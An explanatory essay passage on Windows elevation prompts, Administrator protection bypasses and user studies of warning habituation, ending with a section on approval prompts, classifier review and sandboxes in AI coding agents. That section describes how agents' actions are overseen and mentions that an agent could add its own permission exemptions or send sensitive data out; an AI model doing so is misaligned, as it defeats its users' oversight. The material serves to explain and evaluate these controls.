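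For a protected administrator, accessibility programs also ran at the high integrity level but under the user's own account. They read the user's settings, so malware could use those settings to take over an accessibility program and then reach an elevated program without causing a prompt. The first versions of Administrator protection kept this arrangement, which undid much of the benefit of giving elevated programs a separate account.

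Microsoft has since changed accessibility programs to run with a restricted token of the hidden account, so they no longer read the user's settings. According to Google Project Zero, code that gets into any process at the high integrity level can still bypass Administrator protection. Forshaw hopes Microsoft will now treat new ways of getting into such a process as vulnerabilities.

Microsoft could not easily remove this exception. Blind users need to be able to use elevated programs, and a prompt before every accessibility program could shut out the people it was meant to protect. Microsoft therefore has to rely on keeping accessibility programs secure, and five separate bypasses suggest that it had given this too little attention.

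### When a genuine program asks for the wrong reason

Malware can still call many of the Windows components that used to elevate silently, but Windows now shows a prompt, so Forshaw doesn't count these calls as bypasses. He adds that the details in the prompt, such as the program's name, don't necessarily match what is about to happen.

If malware asks a genuine Windows component to replace a protected file, the user may see a prompt for validly signed Microsoft software. Checking the publisher, as careful users learn to do, wrongly suggests that the request is safe. The component is still a confused deputy, and the user has to decide without knowing who instructed it or what it was told to do.

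Harmful libraries cause a similar problem. spoofy concedes that a program may still load an unsigned library from an unprotected folder. The user sees a prompt for the program but may not realize that a malicious library will load with it. Russinovich described this weakness in 2009, and neither the hidden account nor the fingerprint fixes it.

Forshaw expects that malware will still get administrator rights, if only by forcing users to accept a prompt. But he thinks Administrator protection improves on UAC, provided Microsoft eventually turns it on by default and fixes reported silent bypasses. Like Russinovich in 2007, he says the safest option is not to work as an administrator at all.

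### An interrupted rollout

Microsoft began testing Administrator protection in 2024, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. In May 2025 Microsoft said it aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon". It shipped the feature in an optional update that October but had disabled it by December 1.

Forshaw says the reason was an application compatibility issue, which he thinks was unlikely to be related to the bypasses he had found. Microsoft refers to "a reliability issue" in a note it added to its May 2025 post on January 23, 2026. These may be two descriptions of the same fault. Compatibility problems are unsurprising, since many programs assume that their elevated and ordinary copies share the same settings.

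Administrator Protection returned to test versions of Windows on March 6, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). It was off by default, and administrators had to enable it through company management tools. Later test versions let users turn it on themselves in Settings (Windows Report, *KB5079492 (Dev) & KB5079491 (Beta) Bring Administrator Protection Toggle*).

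The general release began on August 27, 2026, again with the feature off by default. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) lists the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11 as supported. Windows Server and Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops will not be supported until a later release.

An optional update of September 22 brought another fault, which could stop standard users from signing in through remote desktop to a computer that had Administrator protection on, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11, gli ultimi aggiornamenti bloccano Desktop remoto*. The October security updates had the same problem. ITHome reported on October 15 that Microsoft advised turning the feature off temporarily, and that many companies' security settings had turned it on. The fault therefore affected companies that had followed Microsoft's recommendation to give staff standard accounts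 and isolate administrator rights. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported on October 29 that Microsoft had fixed it.

That the feature is off by default matters more than any of these delays. Companies with a security team can turn it on for everybody. Home users whose only account is an administrator account have the most to gain from it, but they are the least likely to look for the setting. Few people ever moved the UAC slider. Until Microsoft changes the default, most of these home users will probably keep the old prompt, which can be bypassed silently.

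### Has Windows gained a security boundary?

Microsoft has given conflicting answers to this question. In a May 2025 post for developers, it wrote that the separate profile made elevation a security boundary. In another description, which a Windows forum reposted in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, Microsoft promised a new boundary "with our support to fix any reported security bugs" and contrasted this with UAC.

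In August 2026, Microsoft withdrew its claim that Administrator protection is a security boundary. According to the release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary" but hardens Windows against attacks that seek higher privileges. Microsoft gave no reason for the change. In documentation from the same day, it still tells customers that malware can no longer silently acquire administrator privileges, a stronger claim than the release notes support.

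The October 2024 revision of the servicing criteria, which was still in force in January 2026, doesn't mention Administrator protection either, and Microsoft says there that it regards a component as a boundary only if it names it as one. But the criteria do list the separation between users, and elevated programs now run as a different user. Malware that tampered with the hidden account's files would arguably cross that boundary. It is less clear whether malware that got Windows to start an administrator program without a prompt would cross it, since it might never touch the other account's data.

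Microsoft has acted closer to its original promise. On June 9, 2026, it disclosed CVE-2026-42829, a vulnerability in Administrator protection that let an attacker who could already run programs on a computer bypass the feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10, and lists three versions of Windows 11 as affected until that month's builds. An ordinary UAC bypass would not normally get a CVE number or its own update.

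That doesn't make Administrator protection a boundary. Under its criteria, Microsoft also promises updates for some security features that aren't boundaries, such as disk encryption, and the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-42829 Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability* belongs in that category, judging by its title. Microsoft can also make exceptions for features that it doesn't normally update. In January 2025 spoofy wrote that Microsoft's bug bounty program for test versions of Windows covered Administrator protection, whereas under the criteria Microsoft offers no bounty for UAC bypasses.

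Microsoft fixed nine bypasses of the feature after Forshaw reported them, and it fixed a tenth in June 2026. That gives companies some reason to rely on the feature, but under the August notes Microsoft could still treat the next bypass as it has treated most UAC bypasses.

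## What prompts achieved against malware and mistakes

Even if Microsoft closed every bypass, an elevation prompt would help only if people refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones. In the experiment that came closest to testing UAC, people who saw an ordinary dialog refused harmful requests only slightly more often. Running programs with standard rights by default probably did more against malware than the prompts did, though the evidence is indirect. There is almost no evidence on whether prompts prevent mistakes.

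### A thousand prompts

Suppose a company's staff answer 1,000 elevation prompts, 2 caused by malware and 998 by programs the staff wanted. These numbers are invented, but malicious requests must be rare compared with the installers and updates that people run. Suppose also that the staff refuse 9 percent of the prompts, the rate Microsoft recorded under Vista's Service Pack 1, and that they refuse without reading, because they are in a hurry or hit the wrong button.

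They then refuse 9 percent of both the malicious and the legitimate requests, or 0.18 malicious requests and about 90 legitimate ones. At this rate, the company would need more than 5,500 prompts to stop one attack, and its staff would also refuse about 500 legitimate requests.

The result changes a lot if people can recognize some of the attacks:

| How people answer | Malicious requests refused (of 2) | Legitimate requests refused (of 998) | Approval rate |
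|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 9% of everything, unread | 0.18 | 90 | 91.0% |
| Refuse half of the malicious requests and 9% of the rest | 1 | 90 | 90.9% |
| Refuse half of the malicious requests and 1% of the rest | 1 | 10 | 98.9% |

Users who refuse half of the malicious requests stop more than five times as many attacks as users who refuse at random, but the two groups' approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. We therefore can't tell from Microsoft's approval rates whether UAC stopped any attacks. A high approval rate can even be a good sign, as in the last row.

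The example overstates the prompt's protection because it assumes that malware triggers the prompt only once. If a user refuses half the time and malware triggers the prompt three times, the user refuses all three requests only one time in eight. A real user might become suspicious after the first refusal, or might click Yes to make the dialog go away.

Stopping one attack can still be worth refusing 90 harmless requests. Most of those refusals delay the user by only a few seconds, because they just start the installer again, while an infection can lose them days of work. But this only holds if people can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

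### Microsoft and Miicr0s0ft

There is little independent research on UAC. In a University of British Columbia thesis, *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*, Motiee wrote that the evidence of people misusing standard accounts and elevation prompts was anecdotal, and set out to study how they actually behaved. Thompson and Buedel (2017), in *Malware Privilege Level vs. Infection Strength on Windows 7*, cite a 2010 study in which most users did not use UAC correctly. That finding doesn't show how many attacks get through, because someone who misunderstands UAC may still cancel an installer they don't recognize.

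The experiments in *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) come closer to an answer. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to review three online games, and secretly ran the third game's website themselves. The site presented Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in as a requirement and, after a pretend download, showed a dialog in the style of Windows Vista and 7, with the word "publisher" in bold as in the UAC installation dialog. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog.

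The researchers compared the plain dialog with versions that drew attention to the publisher's name. Five of the twelve versions show the pattern:

| Dialog | Agreed to install from "Miicr0s0ft" | Agreed to install from "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Small pop-up asking people to look at the publisher | 53 of 97 (55%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) |
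| Moving highlight, with a five-second delay | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

Many people who saw the plain dialog refused, but they did so about as often when it showed Microsoft's real name as when it showed the false one. Of the 87 who saw the false name in the plain dialog, 55 couldn't identify it afterwards.

The moving highlight started at the words "this publisher" in the install option and spread to the publisher's name, while the install option stayed disabled. It roughly halved the number of people who accepted the fake and hardly changed the number who accepted the real one. If a company's staff answered 1,000 prompts at these rates, and 2 were malicious, they would stop an average of 0.8 malicious requests with the plain dialog and 1.4 with the highlighted one. They would also refuse about 38 more legitimate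 requests with the highlight, though that difference could be due to chance.

Making people read the name did not always make them act on it. Of the 31 people who retyped the false publisher name, "Miicr0s0ft", and then agreed to install, 23 could identify it afterwards, so they had noticed it and continued anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software made them feel safe. The researchers tried adding a line saying that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognize, but it did not help enough for them to test it again.

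In a second experiment with 573 people, a game asked for extra permissions. With the plain dialog, 57 percent let it store a website cookie, which is harmless, and 51 percent gave it access to every file on the computer. Making people retype the permission cut file-access approvals to 7 percent, but it also cut cookie approvals to 23 percent. Doubling the delay from five seconds to ten reduced both kinds of approval by similar amounts. Annoying people enough makes them refuse more requests, which looks like caution if researchers count only the dangerous ones. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues avoided this mistake by always including a harmless version.

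The dialogs were drawn on a web page, and some participants may have noticed. They were paid a dollar to review games, so they had little reason to want the plug-in. Real users who have gone looking for a program probably refuse less often. The false name was also an unusually obvious clue, since an attacker can pick a company name with nothing visibly wrong with it. If most people miss "Miicr0s0ft" in a plain dialog, they are unlikely to do much better with a believable name.

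Hiding the purpose of the experiment made the results more trustworthy. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier banking study by Schechter and colleagues, in which two thirds of participants playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. People take more care when they have something of their own to lose, so laboratory studies can exaggerate how careless people are.

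### What repetition does

Participants in those two experiments saw a dialog only once. To study habituation, the same researchers asked 872 people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first only the Yes button worked, and a line of text counted the dialogs so far. Partway through, the No button started working and the line changed to an instruction to press No to finish early.

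Only 14 percent of people with the plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and about six in ten never did. When the dialog blocked the Yes button until people had waited or done something with the text, 44 to 74 percent followed the instruction immediately. Yellow text on black, which had done well with people who had never seen it, was now little better than the plain version. A design that works at first can therefore fail once it is familiar, which is a reason to be careful with Microsoft's lab results for the Windows 7 dialog.

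That experiment had no comparison group that had seen only a few dialogs, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it with such a group in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). Among people with the plain dialog, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. Repetition also weakened some of the attention-getting designs, but not the two that made people interact with the changed text.

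Such designs slow people down. One required people to sweep the mouse across the text before they could click Yes. They took a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five after practice, but even then the design added three to four seconds per dialog, or about an hour over 1,000 dialogs. That may be worthwhile if it stops one more attack, but not for a dialog that appears every time someone prints.

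People who see a UAC prompt only twice a week might regain their attention between prompts, unlike people who answer dialogs nonstop for minutes. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first showed 15 people pictures of warnings and other software in a brain scanner, for about half an hour on each of five days, while a camera tracked their eyes. The average number of points on which their eyes rested in a picture fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

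The scans covered only fifteen people, though each looked at hundreds of pictures, and people can look at a warning without obeying it. The scans are most useful as support for the quicker experiments. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded from a five-day study, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, that single-session experiments are a valid substitute for longer ones.

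The second test by Vance and colleagues measured behavior. Every weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose their course credit if they broke them too often.

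The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start they rejected 87 percent of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent. Other students, chosen at random, saw warnings whose colors, symbols and animations kept changing, and they still rejected 76 percent.

The fall from 87 to 55 percent has more than one possible cause. Students may have stopped reading, or learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules, and some may have just wanted to finish the task. But these explanations applied equally to the students with changing warnings, so the 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that familiarity with a warning's appearance makes people pay less attention to it, and that this inattention affects their behavior.

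UAC users would probably do worse than the students in this study. More than a third of the study's warnings listed a forbidden permission, which often reminded the students why they were checking. Most UAC users rarely see a malicious request, and nobody has given them a list of what to refuse. However, the students rejected forbidden apps somewhat more often after a break of a day or more. That supports DeVaan's argument for making prompts rarer in Windows 7, for which he gave no figures.

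If Windows copied the changing warnings, its elevation prompts would get more attention, but forgeries would be harder to spot. People can recognize a genuine prompt partly because it always looks the same, so a fake with the wrong colors or layout stands out.

### Warnings that people obey

People heed some security messages. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used data that Firefox and Chrome had collected from more than 25 million warnings shown to ordinary users. People continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that collect passwords) and a quarter of Chrome's. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security experts should not give up on communicating with users.

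The data also covered SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website. Firefox users clicked through a third of these warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 70 percent. The warnings were for the same kind of problem, so their design may explain much of the difference, though the browsers also had different users. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning with visual cues that steered people toward the safe choice. After the release, the share of users who turned back rose from 37 to 62 percent.

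This is stronger evidence than most experiments provide, because the users were in their own homes and offices, on websites they had chosen. However, it measures how often users obeyed warnings, which doesn't show whether they judged the risk correctly. Some people who turned back from an SSL warning were leaving a harmless site whose owner had misconfigured it. A warning that frightened everyone away would score perfectly on this measure, even though it would greatly annoy users by keeping them from harmless sites.

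The browser warnings did much better than an elevation prompt because a browser shows its malware warning when a site is on a list of suspected dangerous sites, so someone who obeys without thinking is usually right. Windows shows a UAC prompt whenever a program requests administrator rights, which nearly every installer does. People seem to have learned correctly from both kinds of prompt, and the users who clicked through UAC without thinking were usually right to do so because it was almost never about anything dangerous.

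For the same reason, Microsoft can borrow only so much from Chrome. Google could steer people toward leaving a site because leaving was usually safe and caused little inconvenience. If Microsoft designed UAC to push people toward No, it would mostly stop them from installing software they wanted.

Akhawe and Felt also found this pattern within SSL warnings. People were least likely to obey the most common type, which the researchers saw as a sign of fatigue. People may also have learned from experience that this warning was usually a false alarm, if the most common error was the one most often caused by careless website owners. Fewer false alarms would help in either case, but a brighter dialog would help only if the cause was fatigue.

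### What malware lost, and what it kept

UAC could protect people even if they answered its prompts wrongly or not at all. Because Vista ran programs with standard rights by default, malware written for Windows XP could no longer copy itself into the system folders or change settings for every user. Its attempts failed, or virtualization redirected them to the user's private folder, where they had much less effect.

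Russinovich expected this benefit to be temporary because attackers, like ordinary software developers, could adapt by using only the user's own folders and settings. Attackers even had an advantage, since they didn't have to support old customers or keep old features working.

How much standard rights limit an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key, can encrypt every document the user can change without administrator rights. For a family with one shared account, that includes all the files they care about. With administrator rights, it could also delete the restore copies that Windows keeps and encrypt other users' files on the same computer.

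Microsoft's *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to User Accounts on Windows XP* lists destroyed data and reformatted disks among the effects of malware, and calls standard accounts an important part of a layered defense. Standard rights stop a program from reformatting the system disk but not from destroying the user's own files, which are usually harder to replace than Windows.

Some of the benefit is permanent, because malware with standard rights can't install itself in the core of the operating system, where it could hide from antivirus software. Cleaning up is also easier, since the infection can only have changed one user's files and settings, and a technician can work from an uninfected account. Standard rights therefore do more to limit how deep an infection goes and how long it lasts than to limit theft, which takes only minutes.

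A count of vulnerabilities suggests a larger benefit. BeyondTrust's *Why Less Is More with Admin Rights* reports on an analysis of 256 vulnerabilities that Microsoft published in 2010, from which the company concluded that working without administrator rights would better protect businesses from 75 percent of the critical ones in Windows 7. BeyondTrust sells software for managing administrator rights, so it had an interest in a high number. The analysis also counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that criminals used every day counts as much as one they never used.

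The 75 percent figure supports giving users standard rights, not showing them prompts. The effect of a prompt depends on what would happen without it. On Windows XP, malware started by an administrator had full rights immediately, so a prompt is an improvement because it gives the user a chance to refuse. But if a company already sets Windows to refuse every elevation request from its staff, switching to prompts makes their work easier and their computers less safe, because someone might approve a request from malware.

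### Computers with UAC turned off

Attackers' own behavior gives some indirect evidence. BeyondTrust relays a warning from Joe Faulhaber of Microsoft's malware research center that turning off UAC makes infection more likely. Faulhaber listed several malware families with variants that turn it off themselves:

- Sality, a virus
- Alureon, a rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system)
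- fake antivirus programs such as FakePAV
- worms that spread through Windows' Autorun feature
- Bancos, which steals banking details

Attackers would hardly bother to write this code if the prompts weren't at least a nuisance to them. In the finished version of Windows 7, a program with standard rights can't simply change the UAC setting, so malware that does so has normally obtained administrator rights already. It probably turns UAC off so that whatever it installs next can get administrator rights without a prompt that might alert the owner. The existence of this code doesn't show how often the prompts stopped an infection.

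Because malware can turn UAC off, it is also hard to measure UAC's effect by comparing infection rates on computers with it on and off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computers have UAC off, and UAC has no effect on infections. Malware infects 5 percent of each group, which is 5 computers with UAC off and 45 with it on. If the malware then turns UAC off on 20 of the 45, a survey taken afterward will show infections on 25 of the 120 computers with UAC off (21 percent) and 25 of the 880 with it on (3 percent). UAC would appear to cut the risk of infection to about a seventh. People who turn off security features may also be more careless about what they download, which would exaggerate UAC's apparent effect further.

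Comparing infection rates between versions of Windows has other problems. If computers with Vista had fewer infections than those with XP, the prompt would be only one possible reason. Vista also introduced standard rights by default, integrity levels and Internet Explorer's Protected Mode. Its users had newer machines and may have installed updates more reliably. Attackers tend to write malware for the most widely used system, which in Vista's early years was XP. Comparing Vista with Windows 7 would better isolate the prompt's effect, since both started programs with standard rights but prompted at different rates. However, Windows 7 also changed much else and had different buyers.

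Microsoft's own comparison of two UAC settings before the release of Windows 7 avoided the difference between versions, but it came without infection counts.

A laboratory can remove most of these confounders by running the same malware once with standard rights and once with administrator rights, then comparing the damage. Thompson and Buedel studied how privilege level affects the strength of an infection on Windows 7. Such a test can show how much a given piece of malware gains from administrator rights, but the result depends heavily on the samples chosen. Standard rights will look very effective against old malware that expects administrator rights and useless against later malware written to work without them.

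Even a perfect test with malware samples would not show how people respond to the prompt. Measuring that would require giving large, comparable groups of real users different prompts for months and counting how many harmful programs got administrator rights in each group. Microsoft was in the best position to do this because it controlled the default setting on hundreds of millions of computers and already received data from many of them.

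### Slips and misjudgments

People make two kinds of mistake with administrator rights. In a slip, they do something they did not intend, such as double-clicking the wrong icon. In a misjudgment, they do what they intended but are wrong about the result, as when someone installs a free "cleaning" tool that fills the computer with advertisements.

A prompt can help users catch a slip even when it gives them no new information. They know what they meant to do, so an unexpected program name, or just an unexpected interruption, may be enough to make them notice the mistake. Habituation weakens this protection, because someone who clicks Yes automatically will also confirm a slip.

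Many mistakes, however, never trigger a prompt. Users need no administrator rights to delete the wrong folder of their own documents. Once a technician has approved a disk-management tool, they can erase the wrong disk without seeing another UAC prompt. UAC controls which programs get administrator rights, but the damaging mistake often comes later, inside the program. A confirmation from the tool itself, showing the disk's name and size, would come at a better time.

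sudo's password request comes at a good moment, after the user has typed the command and before it runs. Someone who has put a space in the wrong place, and so is about to delete a whole directory instead of one file inside it, has a second or two to notice and cancel. But during the five-minute grant the command runs at once, as two of the five commands in the earlier timeout example did. The people who run the most commands as root, and so have the most opportunities for a slip, get the fewest pauses per command.

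Misjudgments are harder to catch. A user who has decided to install the cleaning tool will approve a prompt to run it unless the prompt gives them new information that changes their mind. A file name alone will correct a misjudgment only by luck. The publisher's name can help, but only if the user reads it and knows what it implies. The 23 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and still agreed to install had that information but missed what it implied.

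A credential prompt can sometimes correct a user's mistake by bringing in a second person. A child who wants to install a game has to ask a parent, and an office worker has to ask a technician. The second person hasn't already decided that the program is safe, so they may notice what the user overlooked. But a technician who types the password 20 times a day will get used to the prompt as well.

Neither Microsoft nor sudo's developers appear to have published any measurement of how many mistakes their prompts prevented. Microsoft recorded which answer people chose, and sudo's log can show which commands ran, but these records can't be used to count prevented mistakes because they don't show what the user meant to do.

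Some of the 90 refusals of legitimate programs in the thousand prompts may have been useful, because the user had opened the wrong program and wanted to cancel. If that was true of a third of them, the prompts stopped 30 mistakes for every 0.18 attacks. Most of those mistakes would have been harmless, because opening the wrong program with administrator rights does no damage until the user does something in it. To find out how many were worth stopping, researchers would have to ask people why they cancelled, immediately after they did it.

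## Approval prompts in AI agents

Coding agents, which write and test software for a person, can run hundreds of commands in a day. Hardly any of these commands need administrator rights, so UAC and sudo rarely prompt for them, and agent makers have built their own approval prompts. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can ask a person before a risky action, and by mid-2026 both could also let a second AI model answer in the person's place.

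### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a website. After the agent changes some files, its next step is to run "npm test", which starts the project's tests. The model can only propose this command, and Claude Code, the program around the model, controls whether it runs.

Claude Code first compares the command with the user's rules. According to Anthropic, it checks the rules that forbid an action, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow it, and applies the first one that matches. A broad prohibition therefore can't have exceptions, whereas in sudo's policy a later rule overrides an earlier one. Many commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt.

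If no rule covers "npm test" and Claude Code is in Manual mode, it shows a prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and four answers:

- "Yes" runs this one command.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" also allows later commands that begin with "npm test".
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs the command and lets a second model review later actions.
- "No" refuses.

The second answer creates a standing permission. Claude Code writes it to a settings file in the project's repository and applies it to every later session there. The permission depends on the wording of the command and the project, whereas a sudo time stamp depends on the terminal and the time, whatever the command. Neither is clearly safer. A saved rule can't spread to unrelated commands, but it lasts until someone deletes it, and a project's tests may do something quite different a year later.

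Microsoft refused to let Windows users exempt programs in this way, partly because an installer could have added its own program to the list. An AI agent could likewise add its own exemptions, so Claude Code treats its settings folder as protected. In auto mode, the second model reviews changes there even if a rule would allow them.

In Claude Code, permission to edit files without further prompts ends with the session. It covers many different edits, so it makes sense for it to expire sooner than permission for one kind of command. Claude Code offers longer grants only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. sudo has no such rule for its five-minute grant.

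The prompt also makes refusal more useful than it is in UAC, where a user can choose No but can't add a comment. A developer can add a comment to "No", such as a request to run only one of the tests, and the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. People may refuse more readily when refusing doesn't end the task.

### A second model as reviewer

In auto mode, Claude Code sends most commands to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether they may run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except any that would allow practically everything. It then approves read-only actions and most edits in the project folder without sending them to the classifier, which reviews most of what remains.

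If the developer hasn't written a rule for "npm test", the classifier receives the command along with the developer's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the project's written instructions. By default it blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses, changing a live website or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It should allow an ordinary test run. If the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, usually as the name of the rule, and the agent can try another approach.

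A developer can approve a blocked action in the conversation, but the message has to be specific. For example, to let the agent overwrite a shared branch, which is one line of a project's history, the developer has to name the branch. General permission to overwrite branches isn't enough. The approval covers only that action unless the developer makes clear that it is meant to last.

Developers can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces such an instruction even if its default rules would allow the action. But it rereads the conversation to find the instruction at every check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

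After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Auto mode resumes when the person approves the next action. If Anthropic's server is reviewing an action and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an option. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and later versions extended that to interactive sessions on every plan. Windows 7 also removed prompts by default, but it did so for particular Windows components, regardless of what the user had asked for. Auto mode's classifier considers what an action would do and whether the user requested it. These are better criteria, but a model will sometimes misjudge them, while a signature check gives the same result every time.

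Claude Code also has a mode that skips nearly all prompts and checks. Anthropic says to use it only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't do damage.

### The same command in Codex

Codex may not need to ask before running "npm test". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally runs with network access off in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. On the developer's computer, the sandbox typically confines Codex to the current project. Tests that read and write only project files stay within these limits.

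OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. There are three common policies:

- With "untrusted", Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set.
- With "on-request", it works freely in the sandbox and asks when it needs to go further.
- With "never", it doesn't stop for approval.

If the tests have to download a file, Codex has to ask for approval under "on-request" because the command needs the network. Codex prompts based on what a command has to access, while Claude Code's Manual mode prompts mainly based on the command's text. Codex's approach should produce fewer prompts, and each one tells the developer that the agent is trying to reach something outside the project. A sandbox doesn't protect the project itself, though, since an agent that may edit the website's files can also ruin them.

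By default, Codex sends approval requests to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sends them to a second Codex agent instead, without changing the sandbox. This agent considers what the user wanted, the context, the security policy and the action's likely effect. It is meant to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords or broadly weakening security.

In Codex, the "never" setting removes the approval prompts but keeps the sandbox. Only "full access" removes both, and Codex then runs with the user's ordinary rights, much like any other program the user starts.

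Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands. In auto mode, the agent can list the internet addresses that a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code lets only that command connect to those addresses, which is a narrower permission than any UAC can grant.

| Choice | What can run without a person's approval | When it ends |
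|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, "Yes" | The one command | When the command has run |
| Claude Code, edits for the session | File edits | When the session ends |
| Claude Code, "don't ask again" | Commands with the same opening words, in one repository | When someone deletes the rule |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Whatever the classifier accepts | When the user switches modes, with pauses after repeated blocks |
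| Claude Code, checks off | Nearly everything | When the user leaves the mode or the session |
| Codex, "untrusted" | Commands in a trusted set | When the user changes the policy |
| Codex, "on-request" | Anything within the sandbox | When the user changes the policy |
| Codex, full access | Everything the user's account can do | When the user changes the setting |

### Ninety-seven percent

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Consumer administrators approved 91 percent of UAC prompts under Windows Vista Service Pack 1. Neither rate alone shows whether people were paying attention.

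Anthropic can compare how users respond to single prompts and to whole plans, a comparison Microsoft never had for User Account Control. Claude Code can present a plan for a task before it starts, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, so they evidently don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, while there is little reason to reject a routine test run. The gap between the two rejection rates therefore shows that users have opinions about plans, but it is weaker evidence that they overlook dangerous commands.

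Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the earlier experiments on habituation, and the setting was closer to real work than answering dialogs under time pressure.

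Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. A prompt after the classifier's approval would therefore have added almost nothing with these testers, though it might add more with a developer who knows the project.

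People are probably more careful than the study suggests. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, like the role-players in the earlier banking study, and some may have assumed that a command in a paid exercise must be safe. More importantly, Anthropic doesn't say how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. Even so, the difference between 14 and 89 percent is too large for these problems to explain easily.

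The best argument for changing the default may be that many users had already bypassed or loosened the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because it can run any script it receives. If both figures are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limit. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

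At most about one in eight Vista users had UAC turned off. Claude Code's users had turned off far more of their protection, so a softer default could restore more of it than in Windows 7. Auto mode is even stricter than many users' previous setups because it ignores their broadest allow rules.

The number of requests helps explain the difference. In Microsoft's test of Windows 7, more than two prompts in a session irritated people. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 100 prompts a day, a developer who spent ten seconds on each would spend about 17 minutes reading them, plus the time to get back to work after each interruption. Someone who answers each in one second saves 15 of those minutes, and on nearly every day nothing bad happens. Agents' makers can remove many of these requests without any reviewer, as Codex does for commands that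 stay inside the sandbox.

### Agents with their own Windows account

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced separate Windows accounts for agents, beginning with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a user's programs. Windows runs this agent under its own standard account instead of the user's. Administrator protection similarly runs elevated programs under a separate account, but that account has more rights than the user's, while the agent's has fewer.

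The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The person can keep using the computer, watch the agent and take over. The workspace also limits what the agent can see of the person's desktop. Microsoft says it built the workspace on recognized security boundaries, which it will defend under its servicing criteria. That is a stronger promise than it has made for UAC or now makes for Administrator protection, although the feature is experimental.

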